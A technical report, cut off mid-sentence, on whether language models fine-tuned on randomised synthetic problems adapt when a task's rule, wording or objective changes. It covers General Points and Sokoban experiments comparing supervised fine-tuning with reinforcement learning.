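# How language models fine-tuned on randomised examples behave when the task specification changes

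## What training randomises and what changes in use

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the network's units act on one another. Even a mid-sized model has several billion weights. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives them their first useful values. Developers can then fine-tune this general model, training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples to make it good at a particular job.

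Good training examples are often scarce, so developers turn to synthetic data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as artificial information that mimics real data and comes from algorithms or simulations. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as arithmetic, puzzles or simple games, developers can easily write a program that generates many versions of the same problem with different numbers, names or layouts.

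But such a program usually varies only a small part of what defines the task. The rule, the wording and the form of the answer tend to stay the same across examples. When one of these changes in use, the model sometimes adapts and sometimes keeps solving the old task, giving fluent but wrong answers. Researchers disagree about what determines which happens.

### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to reproduce given answers. Each example pairs a prompt x with a reference answer y\*, to which the model assigns some probability π(y\* | x). Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log π(y\* | x), the objective given in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025). The loss on an example is about 0.69 when the reference answer has probability 0.5, and about 0.11 when it has probability 0.9. This loss doesn't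 depend on how the model reaches the answer, so a shortcut that always produces y\* does as well as working out the answer from the rule in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no reference answers. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the variant that Lin and colleagues use, the model answers the same prompt several times, and what counts is how far each score lies above or below the average of the group. (If all the answers score the same, that prompt contributes nothing.)

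Under either method, the model may write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer. This matters most for SFT, where the developer must choose whether the reference text includes the reasoning or only the final answer.

### What a problem generator draws and what it leaves alone

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the programs that produce such problems. Each program has an input template (a text with gaps), a generator that fills the gaps with randomly drawn values, and a verifier that scores the model's output. The template for sorting is an instruction to sort {N} numbers in ascending order, followed by {array}. If the generator draws N = 4 and the array 7, 2, 9, 4, an ordinary sorting routine supplies the correct answer, 2, 4, 7, 9.

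The program doesn't always need a solver. To make an integration problem, it can pick a function, differentiate it and show only the derivative, with the original function as the answer. For Sudoku, it can blank out cells in a finished grid and check any proposed solution against the constraints. Such a checker is enough for RL, but SFT also needs an answer to imitate.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such templates for competition mathematics, each with a measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix or the number of letters in a counting problem. An experimenter can therefore train a model on problems below some level of complexity and test it on problems above that level.

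*Task parameters* are the quantities that a generator draws at random. (Machine-learning papers also call a model's weights "parameters", but this report always calls them weights.) The *specification* is everything else that defines the task: the rule, the objective, the wording and the answer format. A *fixed element* is a part of the specification that is the same in every training example. In the sorting problems, the array is a task parameter and the words "in ascending order" are a fixed element.

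This distinction is easy to miss because random problems look so varied. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which presents a library of procedurally generated reasoning tasks, argues that memorisation stops being a concern once no two generated problems are identical. That is true of memorised answers to particular problems, but if every task asks for an array to be sorted "in ascending order", a model could ignore that phrase through a million different arrays without making a mistake.

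### General Points

Much of the dispute concerns one card game, General Points, which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built for *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The player receives four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card exactly once. The formula may use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. An ace is worth 1, and number cards are worth the number they show. The prompt specifies whether J, Q and K all count as 10 or count as 11, 12 and 13.

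A program deals four cards from a standard deck of 52, and a solver makes sure that the hand has at least one solution. The model must list the cards, then their values, and then give its formula. In the RL version, a legal formula equal to 24 earns 5 points, a legal formula with any other value loses 1, and most illegal formulas lose 3.

Take the hand J, 4, 2, 8. If J counts as 10, this works:

(10 − 4) × (8 / 2) = 6 × 4 = 24.

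Now let the prompt state that J counts as 11. The same formula gives 7 × 4 = 28, which is wrong, and the player needs something else:

11 × 2 + 8 / 4 = 22 + 2 = 24.

No formula solves this hand under both rules. Each card appears only once, so changing the value of J changes the result unless a zero made from the other cards cancels J out. Making zero from 4, 2 and 8 takes all three cards (8 − 4 × 2 = 0), so none are left to make 24. The hand is therefore a *conflict item*, a test item whose correct answer differs between the training specification and the altered one.

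About a third of random four-card hands contain no face card (before the solver removes the impossible ones), and those hands are the same problem under either rule. A model could solve all of them while ignoring the new rule, which is presumably why Chu and colleagues required at least one face card in their altered test. On conflict items, the *old-rule score* is also useful. It is the share of answers to the altered task that would be correct under the training rule, and it helps distinguish a model that still follows the old rule from one that makes arithmetic errors. For example, (J − 4) × (8 / 2) equals 24 when J is 10, as in training, but 28 when J is 11.

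The game has only 1,820 different hands if suits and order don't matter, and Lin and colleagues put the number of demonstrations in Chu and colleagues' dataset at 800,000. Randomising the cards therefore does not rule out that a model has memorised the hands, whereas randomising long arrays would largely rule out memorisation.

A gap in the template also doesn't guarantee variation. The template that Lin and colleagues print has gaps for the target number, the number of cards, the sentence about face cards, and the cards themselves. If a training run always fills the first three gaps with the same contents, those three are fixed elements and only the cards are task parameters.

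A specification can also change in one part of a prompt and stay the same in another. In the sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the altered rule, the task description counts the face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but the description of the answer format still counts them as 10. This may be an error only in the printed figure. If the experimental prompts had it too, the model was given two conflicting rules, and a wrong answer would be harder to interpret.

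### Training pairs and pairs in use

Write z for the task parameters and s for the specification. A training set then consists of pairs

(z₁, s₀), (z₂, s₀), (z₃, s₀), …

in which z is a fresh random draw each time and s₀ never changes. In use, the model meets pairs (z, s₁). In the worked hand, z is J, 4, 2, 8; s₀ includes "J counts as 10" and s₁ includes "J counts as 11".

Statisticians would call this distribution shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any case where the training and test data come from different probability distributions. A test problem is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same process as the training examples, and *out-of-distribution* otherwise.

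One might hope to measure how different, and to read the expected damage off the measurement. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, prove a bound of this type:

expected loss in use ≤ average training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

B is the largest possible loss on a single problem, and Δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If every training prompt contains s₀ and every prompt in use contains s₁, no prompt can come from both distributions, so Δ = 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound holds but is not useful here. Δ is also 1 if s₀ and s₁ differ only by a comma. Because Δ doesn't separate harmless changes from harmful ones, it makes sense to sort the changes by kind.

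### Five kinds of change

Zhao and colleagues sort changes by task, length and format. A slightly finer division is more useful here, because a new rule and a new objective would both fall under "task". Several examples below involve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The first four rows come from Lin and colleagues' experiments, and the last reverses one of Zeng and colleagues' templates.

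| Kind of change | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Values outside the trained range | Card values from 1 to 10 | A card worth 17 |
| Larger or harder instances | Sokoban on a 6 × 6 grid with one box | A 10 × 10 grid with two boxes |
| New wording or answer format | Moves written as up, down, left, right | The same moves written as 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A changed rule | J, Q and K count as 10 | J, Q and K count as 5 |
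| A changed objective | Find the x that minimises f(x) | Find the x that maximises f(x) |

In the first two rows, the specification stays at s₀ but the task parameters come from a new source. In the other three, the specification changes to s₁.

"Harder" here means requiring more of the same work. For example, Sun and colleagues train models to count the rectangles inside an octagon and test them on a dodecagon. They distinguish this from problems that combine two separately learned skills and from problems that need a different strategy. Neither of those belongs in the second row.

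The rule and the objective can also be hard to tell apart. Roughly, the rule defines what the symbols mean and which moves are legal, and the objective defines what counts as success. In General Points the objective is the target number. Chu and colleagues' program accepts any positive integer as the target, but they kept it at 24 in every experiment, so their results are direct evidence about a changed rule but not about a changed objective.

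Real changes often combine more than one kind of change. In the worked hand, making J worth 11 changes the rule and also introduces a card value above 10, which no training hand contained. Lin and colleagues separated the two by also testing with face cards worth 5, which changes the rule without introducing a new card value. In that version, the old formula for J, 4, 2, 8 gives (5 − 4) × (8 / 2) = 4, and a correct one is 8 × (5 − 4 / 2) = 24.

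Different changes to the task need separate tests, because a model can do well on one and fail on others. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on bare answers, varying the value of the face cards from one example to the next. The model then solved 71% of hands in which face cards counted as 5, a value they never had in training. It solved only 9% of hands when face cards counted as 12, 3% of hands containing a number from 14 to 19, and 1% of hands with five cards instead of four.

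So a result on one kind of change does not establish a result on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests this more generally by checking whether a model's scores on different out-of-distribution test sets rise and fall together during fine-tuning, after controlling for in-distribution performance. The scores move together for some pairs of test sets and in opposite directions for others, and a pair that agrees in one model can disagree in another. The same caution applies to model size, because the General Points results of Chu and colleagues come from a model with 11 billion weights and do not measure the behaviour of far larger frontier models.

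### Why the training data leave the matter open

Suppose again that every training example has the specification s₀. Two procedures then fit the training set perfectly. One uses both z and s to work out the answer that s requires, while the other uses only z and gives the answer that s₀ would require. Both produce the reference answer under SFT and receive the full reward under RL. Their answers differ only when the specification changes to s₁. Models fine-tuned with SFT have failed after one such change, to the card values in General Points.

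A pretrained model usually has some ability to follow instructions before fine-tuning begins, which ought to favour the first procedure. There are four views on what makes a model read the new rule instead of repeating the old one, and they disagree about whether this ability survives fine-tuning and whether it is enough. One emphasises what the training data varied, another the training method, and a third whether the rule appeared as a general principle or only through worked examples. The fourth holds that there are some changes that no amount of randomising will prepare a model for.

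## The view that models ignore whatever training never varied

On this view, fine-tuning on randomised problems teaches a model to use the parts of the prompt that change between examples and ignore the parts that don't. If J counts as 10 in every training prompt for a card game, the model can solve every hand without using the sentence about J, so changing that sentence doesn't change its answers. The obvious remedy is to vary the rule as well as the cards during training.

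The argument for this view is strong, but it shows only that the training data allow a model to ignore an element that never varied. Whether a given model does so depends on its initial weights and how training changed them.

### What the training loss leaves open

Write f(z, s) for the answer a model gives to task parameters z under specification s, and y\*(z, s) for the correct answer. Training on a single specification minimises the average, over all the random draws of z, of

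loss( f(z, s₀), y\*(z, s₀) ).

The altered specification s₁ appears nowhere in this expression, so every function that is right on all (z, s₀) has the same training loss, whatever it does under s₁. Training on another million hands adds constraints on f(z, s₀) but none on f(z, s₁). A held-out test from the same generator also uses only s₀, so a model can get a perfect score on it and still fail when the prompt specifies s₁.

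But a trained model still gives some answer under s₁, and a toy model with three weights shows what determines it. Let the model's answer be a·z + b·s + c, and let the correct answer be z + 3s. In training s is always 1, so the correct answer is always z + 3, and any weights with a = 1 and b + c = 3 fit perfectly. When s changes to 2, the correct answer becomes z + 6, while the model gives z + 2b + c, which equals z + 3 + b. This is correct if b = 3, but if b = 0 the model still gives the old answer, z + 3.

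Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Because s is always 1, b and c affect the loss in the same way, so each step changes them by the same amount and b − c never changes. If b and c both start at 0, they both end at 1.5, and the model answers z + 4.5, which is wrong under both rules. If b starts at 3 and c at 0, training leaves them unchanged, and the model adapts correctly. The training data and final loss are the same in both cases.

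The result also depends on the optimiser. If b and c both start at zero and the optimiser takes much larger steps in c than in b, c accounts for nearly all of the 3, and the model keeps to the old rule.

A language model has billions of weights and no single weight for the sentence about J, so nobody can work out its behaviour in this way. But its starting weights, which come from pre-training, have the same role.

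### Earlier evidence

Machine-learning researchers described this gap well before the dispute about card games. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. For instance, some skin-cancer images show a surgeon's ink marks around suspicious lesions, and a model that uses the ink scores better in training than one that looks only at the skin. A model trained on a fixed specification gains no such advantage by ignoring the rule.

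Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the wider family of failures its usual name, shortcut learning, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that many problems of deep learning that seem separate are symptoms of it.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary held-out sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

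The ambiguity in that experiment came from a natural dataset, whereas in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created it deliberately. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets, using only strings on which two rules agree. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings such as ")(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule, the networks fell into separate groups, most of which followed one rule or the other quite consistently.

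Depth, random seed and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all influenced which rule a network followed. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Weight decay made two-layer networks favour nesting and three-layer networks favour counting, so neither rule was easier in general. On the altered strings, a few one-layer networks relied only on the first bracket. They did not use this shortcut on the training data, where it would have failed.

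These networks had no pre-training, whereas a fine-tuned language model has had a great deal. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict how much a feature of the input influences a fine-tuned model: how easily the model can extract the feature after pre-training, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to RL. A rule that never varies gets no evidence from fine-tuning, so its influence depends entirely on how easily the pre-trained model can extract it.

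One argument for this view is that training prefers simple functions, and ignoring the rule sentence is simpler than reading it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes this kind of preference precise by treating learning as compression, in which the best function minimises the length of its own description plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained in the data. If two functions explain the training data equally well, the one with the shorter description is therefore better. For a network trained from scratch, that is probably the function that ignores the rule sentence. But a pretrained model can already follow instructions, so it may have to change more to ignore the sentence than to keep using it.

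### Frozen prompts in Sokoban and General Points

Lin and colleagues tested the view on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Sokoban, they used a search program to solve puzzles on a 6 × 6 grid with one box, which gave 3,981 training examples. Each example paired a position with the correct next move, and the moves were always up, down, left and right. For General Points, they sampled 10,000 demonstrations in which J, Q and K always counted as 10. The reference texts contained answers without reasoning.

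They then changed the instructions. In Sokoban, the moves became 1, 2, 3 and 4, or A, B, C and D, or the arbitrary set \*, &, 1 and M. Every position is then a conflict item, because "up" is never a legal answer under the new instructions. In General Points, the face cards took new values. Success on the altered tasks typically rose briefly early in training and then fell to almost zero, while success on the original task became high.

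A wrong answer might mean that the model can't solve the puzzle or that it isn't following the instructions. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues also measured *validity*. A Sokoban answer is valid if it uses one of the new names, even if the move is bad. A General Points answer is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and forms a legal formula. Validity started high and fell quickly during fine-tuning, so the models could follow the new instructions at first and then lost that ability. Only Qwen in General Points kept a moderate level of validity.

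Low validity doesn't show what the models were doing instead, so Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment, in which the prompt contains the new instructions but the program scores answers by the old rule. The success rate in this environment is the old-rule score. After training on bare answers, Qwen solved 98% of the original Sokoban puzzles and none under any of the three new sets of names, but its old-rule score was 93%. Llama went from 92% to 0%, with an old-rule score of 90%. Both models were still solving the puzzles but using the old names for the moves.

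Llama behaved the same way in General Points. It solved 71% of the original hands and none with face cards worth 5 or 7, and its old-rule score was 68%.

Unlike the previous model, Qwen did not ignore the new sentence. It solved 61% of the original hands, 23% with face cards at 5 and 25% with face cards at 7, but its old-rule score was only 1%. That score would have been near 61% if Qwen had ignored the new sentence. Most of its answers were wrong under both rules, much like those of the toy model that started from zero. Qwen and the previous model had the same demonstrations and the same loss, so the difference between them must come from their starting weights and architecture. This counts against any law that models ignore what never varied, but it is what we would expect from the argument about the loss.

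### Varying the rule in training

Lin and colleagues then varied the elements that had been fixed. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words and explained in the prompt which direction each one stood for. In General Points, they used several rules for the face cards, such as 8 for all three, 9 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9 for J, Q and K. The training loss then depends on whether the model uses the rule. A Sokoban model that identifies the right direction but ignores the explanation can do no better than assign each of the four words a probability of 0.25, which gives a loss of −log 0.25, or about 1.39. A model that uses the explanation can bring the loss close to zero.

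The tables give success rates as percentages. "Varied" means the rule or the action names varied in training, and "reasoning" means the reference texts included a chain of thought. The old-rule score for Sokoban comes only from the version with numbers.

**Sokoban**

| Training | Original | Letters | Numbers | Arbitrary symbols | 10 × 10, one box | 6 × 6, two boxes | 10 × 10, two boxes | Old-rule score |
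|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| Qwen, varied, answers | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| Qwen, varied, reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama, answers | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 30 | 8 | 90 |
| Llama, varied, answers | 91 | 89 | 91 | 85 | 47 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
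| Llama, reasoning | 99 | 32 | 43 | 21 | 60 | 58 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama, varied, reasoning | 99 | 95 | 95 | 99 | 67 | 58 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama, RL | 43 | 18 | 28 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

**General Points**

| Training | Original | Face cards 5 | Face cards 7 | Face cards 12 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards | Old-rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers | 61 | 23 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
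| Qwen, varied, answers | 78 | 71 | 70 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 86 | 80 | 26 | 0 |
| Qwen, varied, reasoning | 96 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 93 | 80 | 87 | 82 | 80 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| Llama, answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 68 |
| Llama, varied, answers | 82 | 64 | 72 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, reasoning | 96 | 91 | 93 | 83 | 86 | 80 | 18 | 0 |
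| Llama, varied, reasoning | 97 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 82 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama, RL | 92 | 87 | 83 | 72 | 76 | 65 | 37 | 0 |

In Sokoban, varying the names in training made a larger difference than any other single change. It raised both models' scores on names not seen in training from 0% to between 84% and 92%, and their old-rule scores fell to zero. Scores on the original puzzles dropped slightly, from 98% to 91% for Qwen and from 92% to 91% for Llama.

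For each row, Lin and colleagues picked the checkpoint (a saved stage of training) with the best average across all the columns except the old-rule score. The altered tests therefore helped to select the models, and a developer who doesn't know what will change couldn't select them this way. Since every row had the same advantage, this can't explain a jump from 0% to 84%. Differences of three or four points are less reliable, particularly as the tables give one figure per method with no spread across repeated runs, and McCoy and colleagues found that such runs can differ widely.

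Checkpoints can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that when models train on long chains of thought, their performance on other kinds of task first falls and then recovers, sometimes rising above its starting level. A short run would show only the fall. Lin and colleagues describe no such recovery in models trained on answers alone for up to 15 passes over the data, so those models probably did not fail because of too little training.

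The remedy also leaves some elements fixed. The training and test mappings that Lin and colleagues print always list the directions in the order up, down, left, right. A model could therefore learn to use the first name in the list for up, the second for down and so on, without using the prompt's definition of each. It would pass all three tests but fail if the list were shuffled. The results give no sign that the models did this, but they don't rule it out. How many specifications a developer has to vary before such shortcuts stop working is a separate question.

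### Where varied rules stop helping

With varied card rules and bare answers, Llama reached 64% when face cards counted as 5 and 72% when they counted as 7, but 10% when they counted as 12 and 6% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Large numbers seem to explain the low scores better than a failure to read the new rule. Llama's answers scored zero under the old rule, and it did just as badly (4%) on hands containing a number from 14 to 19, which are difficult even without a new rule for face cards.

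A likelier explanation is that the model had memorised solutions. As long as no card is worth more than 10, every hand is one of only 715 combinations of four numbers from 1 to 10, and a sample of 10,000 demonstrations is enough to show most of them more than once. If J becomes 5, the hand is still one of the 715, so a model that applies the new rule can reuse a memorised solution, but if J becomes 12, the model needs a formula it has never seen.

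Varied names didn't help with harder puzzles in Sokoban either, though Sokoban has no equivalent of the larger card values. Qwen's score fell from 64% to 53% on the larger grid, and from 19% to 9% when that grid had two boxes. Llama's score fell on two of the three harder versions and rose slightly on the third.

Adding a chain of thought to the training greatly improved results on hands with new card values. After training on varied rules with a chain of thought, both models solved about 90% of the hands in which face cards counted as more than 10, and more than 80% of those with a number from 14 to 19. A model that writes out its attempts can try combinations of numbers it has never combined before. Five cards require a much longer search, and after the same training Qwen solved only 29% of those hands and Llama 23%. The largest Sokoban puzzles also remained hard, with Qwen solving 40%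 and Llama 30%.

To produce the reasoning in the demonstrations, Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each task. They had it write 16 solutions to every problem and kept the correct ones. Their conclusion that SFT can match RL is therefore about SFT on the output of an RL-trained model.

The comparison in the tables is also uneven. The RL runs began from models with ten steps of SFT on this reasoning, and Lin and colleagues don't mention varying the rules for them, so the rows with varied rules and reasoning differ from the RL rows in both data and method. The rows with reasoning and unvaried rules match the RL rows more closely, and there Qwen with SFT does better than Qwen with RL on Sokoban with numbers (80% against 69%) but worse with arbitrary symbols (22% against 55%). Llama with RL learned even the original Sokoban poorly, scoring 43%, so its low scores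 elsewhere are hard to interpret.

### Fixed elements that models still use

The rows with reasoning and unvaried rules are also the best evidence against this view. J, Q and K counted as 10 in all of those training examples, yet both models solved at least 90% of the hands when the face cards counted as 5 or 7 instead. Perhaps the demonstrations tended to restate the card values from the prompt before doing any arithmetic, and the models learned to restate whatever values they found there. If so, this habit was less reliable in Sokoban. Llama solved 43% of the puzzles with numbers as the new names and had an old-rule score of 32%, so it sometimes followed the new instructions and sometimes the old ones.

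Lin and colleagues also tried to preserve the original ability to follow instructions without varying anything. They added a penalty to the SFT loss for moving away from the pretrained model, in one of two forms:

loss = SFT loss + α · KL(fine-tuned model, pretrained model)

loss = SFT loss + α · (squared distance between the new and the old weights).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting weights determine what happens under s₁, keeping the model close to them should help.

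In Sokoban, penalising the distance between weights at α = 0.5 raised Llama's success on puzzles with new names from 0% to between 48% and 67%, and its old-rule score fell from 83% to 0%. Its success on the original puzzles also dropped, from 92% to 77%. These runs were shorter, at five passes over the data, so the baseline differs a little from the one in the table. Qwen also improved under this penalty, to between 23% and 48% at the same strength. The KL results for Qwen are harder to use because two of the three rows repeat Llama's figures exactly, which looks like a copying error.

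In General Points, the penalty mostly stopped the models from learning the game. Llama's best result came from a very weak penalty on the weights, α = 0.01, which raised success from 0% to 17% when face cards counted as 5 and to 25% when they counted as 7, but lowered success on the original hands from 71% to 56%. With α = 0.5, Llama solved only 15% of the original hands. Its old-rule score was also zero, but a model that can hardly solve the old task will have a low old-rule score whether or not it follows the new instructions. The penalties almost never helped Qwen on the new values and often made it worse. Varied rules worked far better than either penalty in both games.

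Inoculation prompting gives another reason to doubt that models ignore constant instructions. When training data contains an unwanted trait, the developer adds an instruction asking for that trait during training, then removes the instruction when the model is used. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the trait then shows up less, but only if the instruction's meaning fits the trait. An instruction that the model ignored couldn't have this effect. The paper's tentative explanation is that the instruction already makes the model likely to produce the trait, so training does less to make the trait general, and the model may learn to show it only when something in the prompt calls for it.

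It isn't obvious why the same thing doesn't protect the rule about J. One possibility is that pretrained models can already do what an inoculating instruction asks, whereas Lin and colleagues' models earned almost no reward in either game before fine-tuning. Their loss on the bare answers was presumably high, so training had to change the models a great deal to lower it.

Changes of wording need separate treatment because a paraphrase doesn't change the correct answer. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) used one fixed instruction to fine-tune Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their performance varied across paraphrases of that instruction. Fine-tuning reduced this variation by about 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, but made no clear difference at 8 billion. *Probabilistic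 Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to draw random numbers from a distribution given in the prompt. All the training prompts followed one template, yet each of the 12 fine-tuned models did better on its worst rewording than the original model did on its best.

Stable performance when an instruction is rephrased is compatible with the view. A model that ignores the instruction will give the same answers however it is worded, and those answers will be as good as before as long as the task is the same. Only a change to the instruction that alters the correct answer can show whether the model understands the instruction or ignores it.

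Varying the wording in training, the counterpart of Lin and colleagues' remedy, helps to a limited extent. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 8 billion weights on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks. Training on several wordings per dataset generally worked better than training on one. On the smallest Llama model, using several wordings but only one in each batch raised the score on the worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answer. Batches that mixed all the wordings of an example did less well, and the researchers found that different wordings pushed 57% to 64% of the weights in conflicting directions. On the larger Llama model, several of the methods with varied wording lowered the score on the worst wording. Under every method tested, performance still differed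 by 40% to 57% between a model's best wording and its worst.

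## The view that the training method decides

Supporters of this view argue that RL preserves more of a model's existing abilities than SFT does, including the ability to read and apply a new rule. This is because, they say, a model trained with RL learns from its own successful answers instead of copying given ones. If two models practise General Points with J always counting as 10, supporters would expect the one trained with RL to do better when J counts as 11.

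Chu and colleagues put the view in its strongest form. SFT still failed on a new rule after they made its demonstrations more varied, and they attributed the failure to the nature of SFT rather than to the data. (The extra variety consisted of mistakes and error messages, not different rules, and Lin and colleagues later showed that SFT on varied rules can adapt.)

### The two objectives

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses in a form that makes them easy to compare:

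SFT loss = −E[ log π(y | x) ], where x comes from D and y comes from π_β

RL loss = −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], where x comes from D and y comes from π.

Here D is the distribution of training prompts, E is the average, and π(y | x) is again the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. In SFT the answers come from π_β, a fixed source such as a solver or another model. In RL they come from the model itself, π, so they change during training. The advantage A(x, y) is how far the answer's score is above or below the average for that prompt. Each RL update holds the answers the model has just written fixed and changes only their probabilities.

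Suppose the model writes four formulas for the hand J, 4, 2, 8, and only one is right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the right formula has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. RL then makes the right formula more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the hand, whereas SFT raises the probability of the reference formula even if the model would almost never have written it.

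### Changed rules in two games

Besides General Points, Chu and colleagues used V-IRL, a simulation of navigation through real cities. The model receives written directions for a route and chooses an action at each point. In training, it turns by naming a compass direction, such as north or southeast, but in the altered version it has to say left, right, slightly left or slightly right. Both tasks also have a version with images, in which the model sees the cards or the street instead of reading a description.

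Chu and colleagues always began by training the model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, with some SFT. From that shared checkpoint, they continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal computation. The table gives the results under the altered rules, as the percentage of hands solved in General Points and the percentage of single actions that were correct in V-IRL.

| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
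|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| General Points, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered them all. RL's gains in General Points are small, and some of a three-point gain could be chance, because a score of 15% on a few hundred test hands has a standard error of about two percentage points.

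The scoring in V-IRL probably makes the collapse to 1.3% look like a greater loss of skill than it was. Moving forward and stopping have the same names under both rules, so a model that kept using compass directions would still get those actions right if it reached them. But an episode ends after two failed attempts at a step, and the routes that Chu and colleagues print all begin with a turn. A model that made only this error would usually fail before it could move. In the image version, the score of 45% on single actions overstates performance, because neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

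Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules the same. After training on black suits, RL raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised success on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That last test has only 18 routes. The gain from RL, from 3 routes to 14, is still convincing, but SFT reduced the number by only one, from 3 to 2.

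### Practice at correcting mistakes

In General Points, the model has up to five attempts at a hand, which counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. After a wrong formula, the model gets a message that it was wrong. The RL runs included these retries and messages, while the main SFT runs used only prompts paired with perfect answers. This could have given RL an unfair advantage, but SFT still lowered performance on the altered rule when its training records included errors and the messages that followed them.

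Most of the benefit of RL depended on the chance to revise. With one attempt per hand, RL improved the altered-rule score by only 0.48 percentage points. For the same amount of computation, the gain was 2.15 points with three attempts, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, found something similar in multiplication. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four-digit by five-digit products, using either RL or SFT on demonstrations that included rechecking. On three-digit by five-digit products, SFT scored 94% and RL 92%. With six digits in the second number, SFT dropped to 49% while RL stayed at 90%, and with nine digits SFT scored 0% and RL 34%.

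To find out where the difference came from, they described each model with three probabilities: p, that an attempt is right; c, that the model keeps a right answer; and w, that it rejects a wrong answer and tries again. The final accuracy is then

p·c / (1 − p(1 − c) − (1 − p)w).

If a model has a 0.2 chance of being right on each attempt and always keeps right answers, its accuracy is 0.2 when it never rejects a wrong answer and 0.33 when it rejects half of them. The RL model still rejected about 40% to 60% of its wrong answers even on the longest problems, while the share that the SFT model rejected fell towards zero. The SFT model's first attempts also got worse more quickly.

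These problems were harder but used the same rule, so the result may not carry over to a new rule. A model that still counts J as 10 when it checks its formula will accept the wrong answer. In General Points, the program checked answers using the new rule, so a model could learn from the program's message that something was wrong, even if it had not read the sentence about J.

### Staying close to the starting model

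Shenfeld and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why RL might preserve old abilities. Many different models can succeed at a new task, and they argue that RL tends to reach one close to the starting model, while SFT can end up far away. They measure the distance with the KL divergence:

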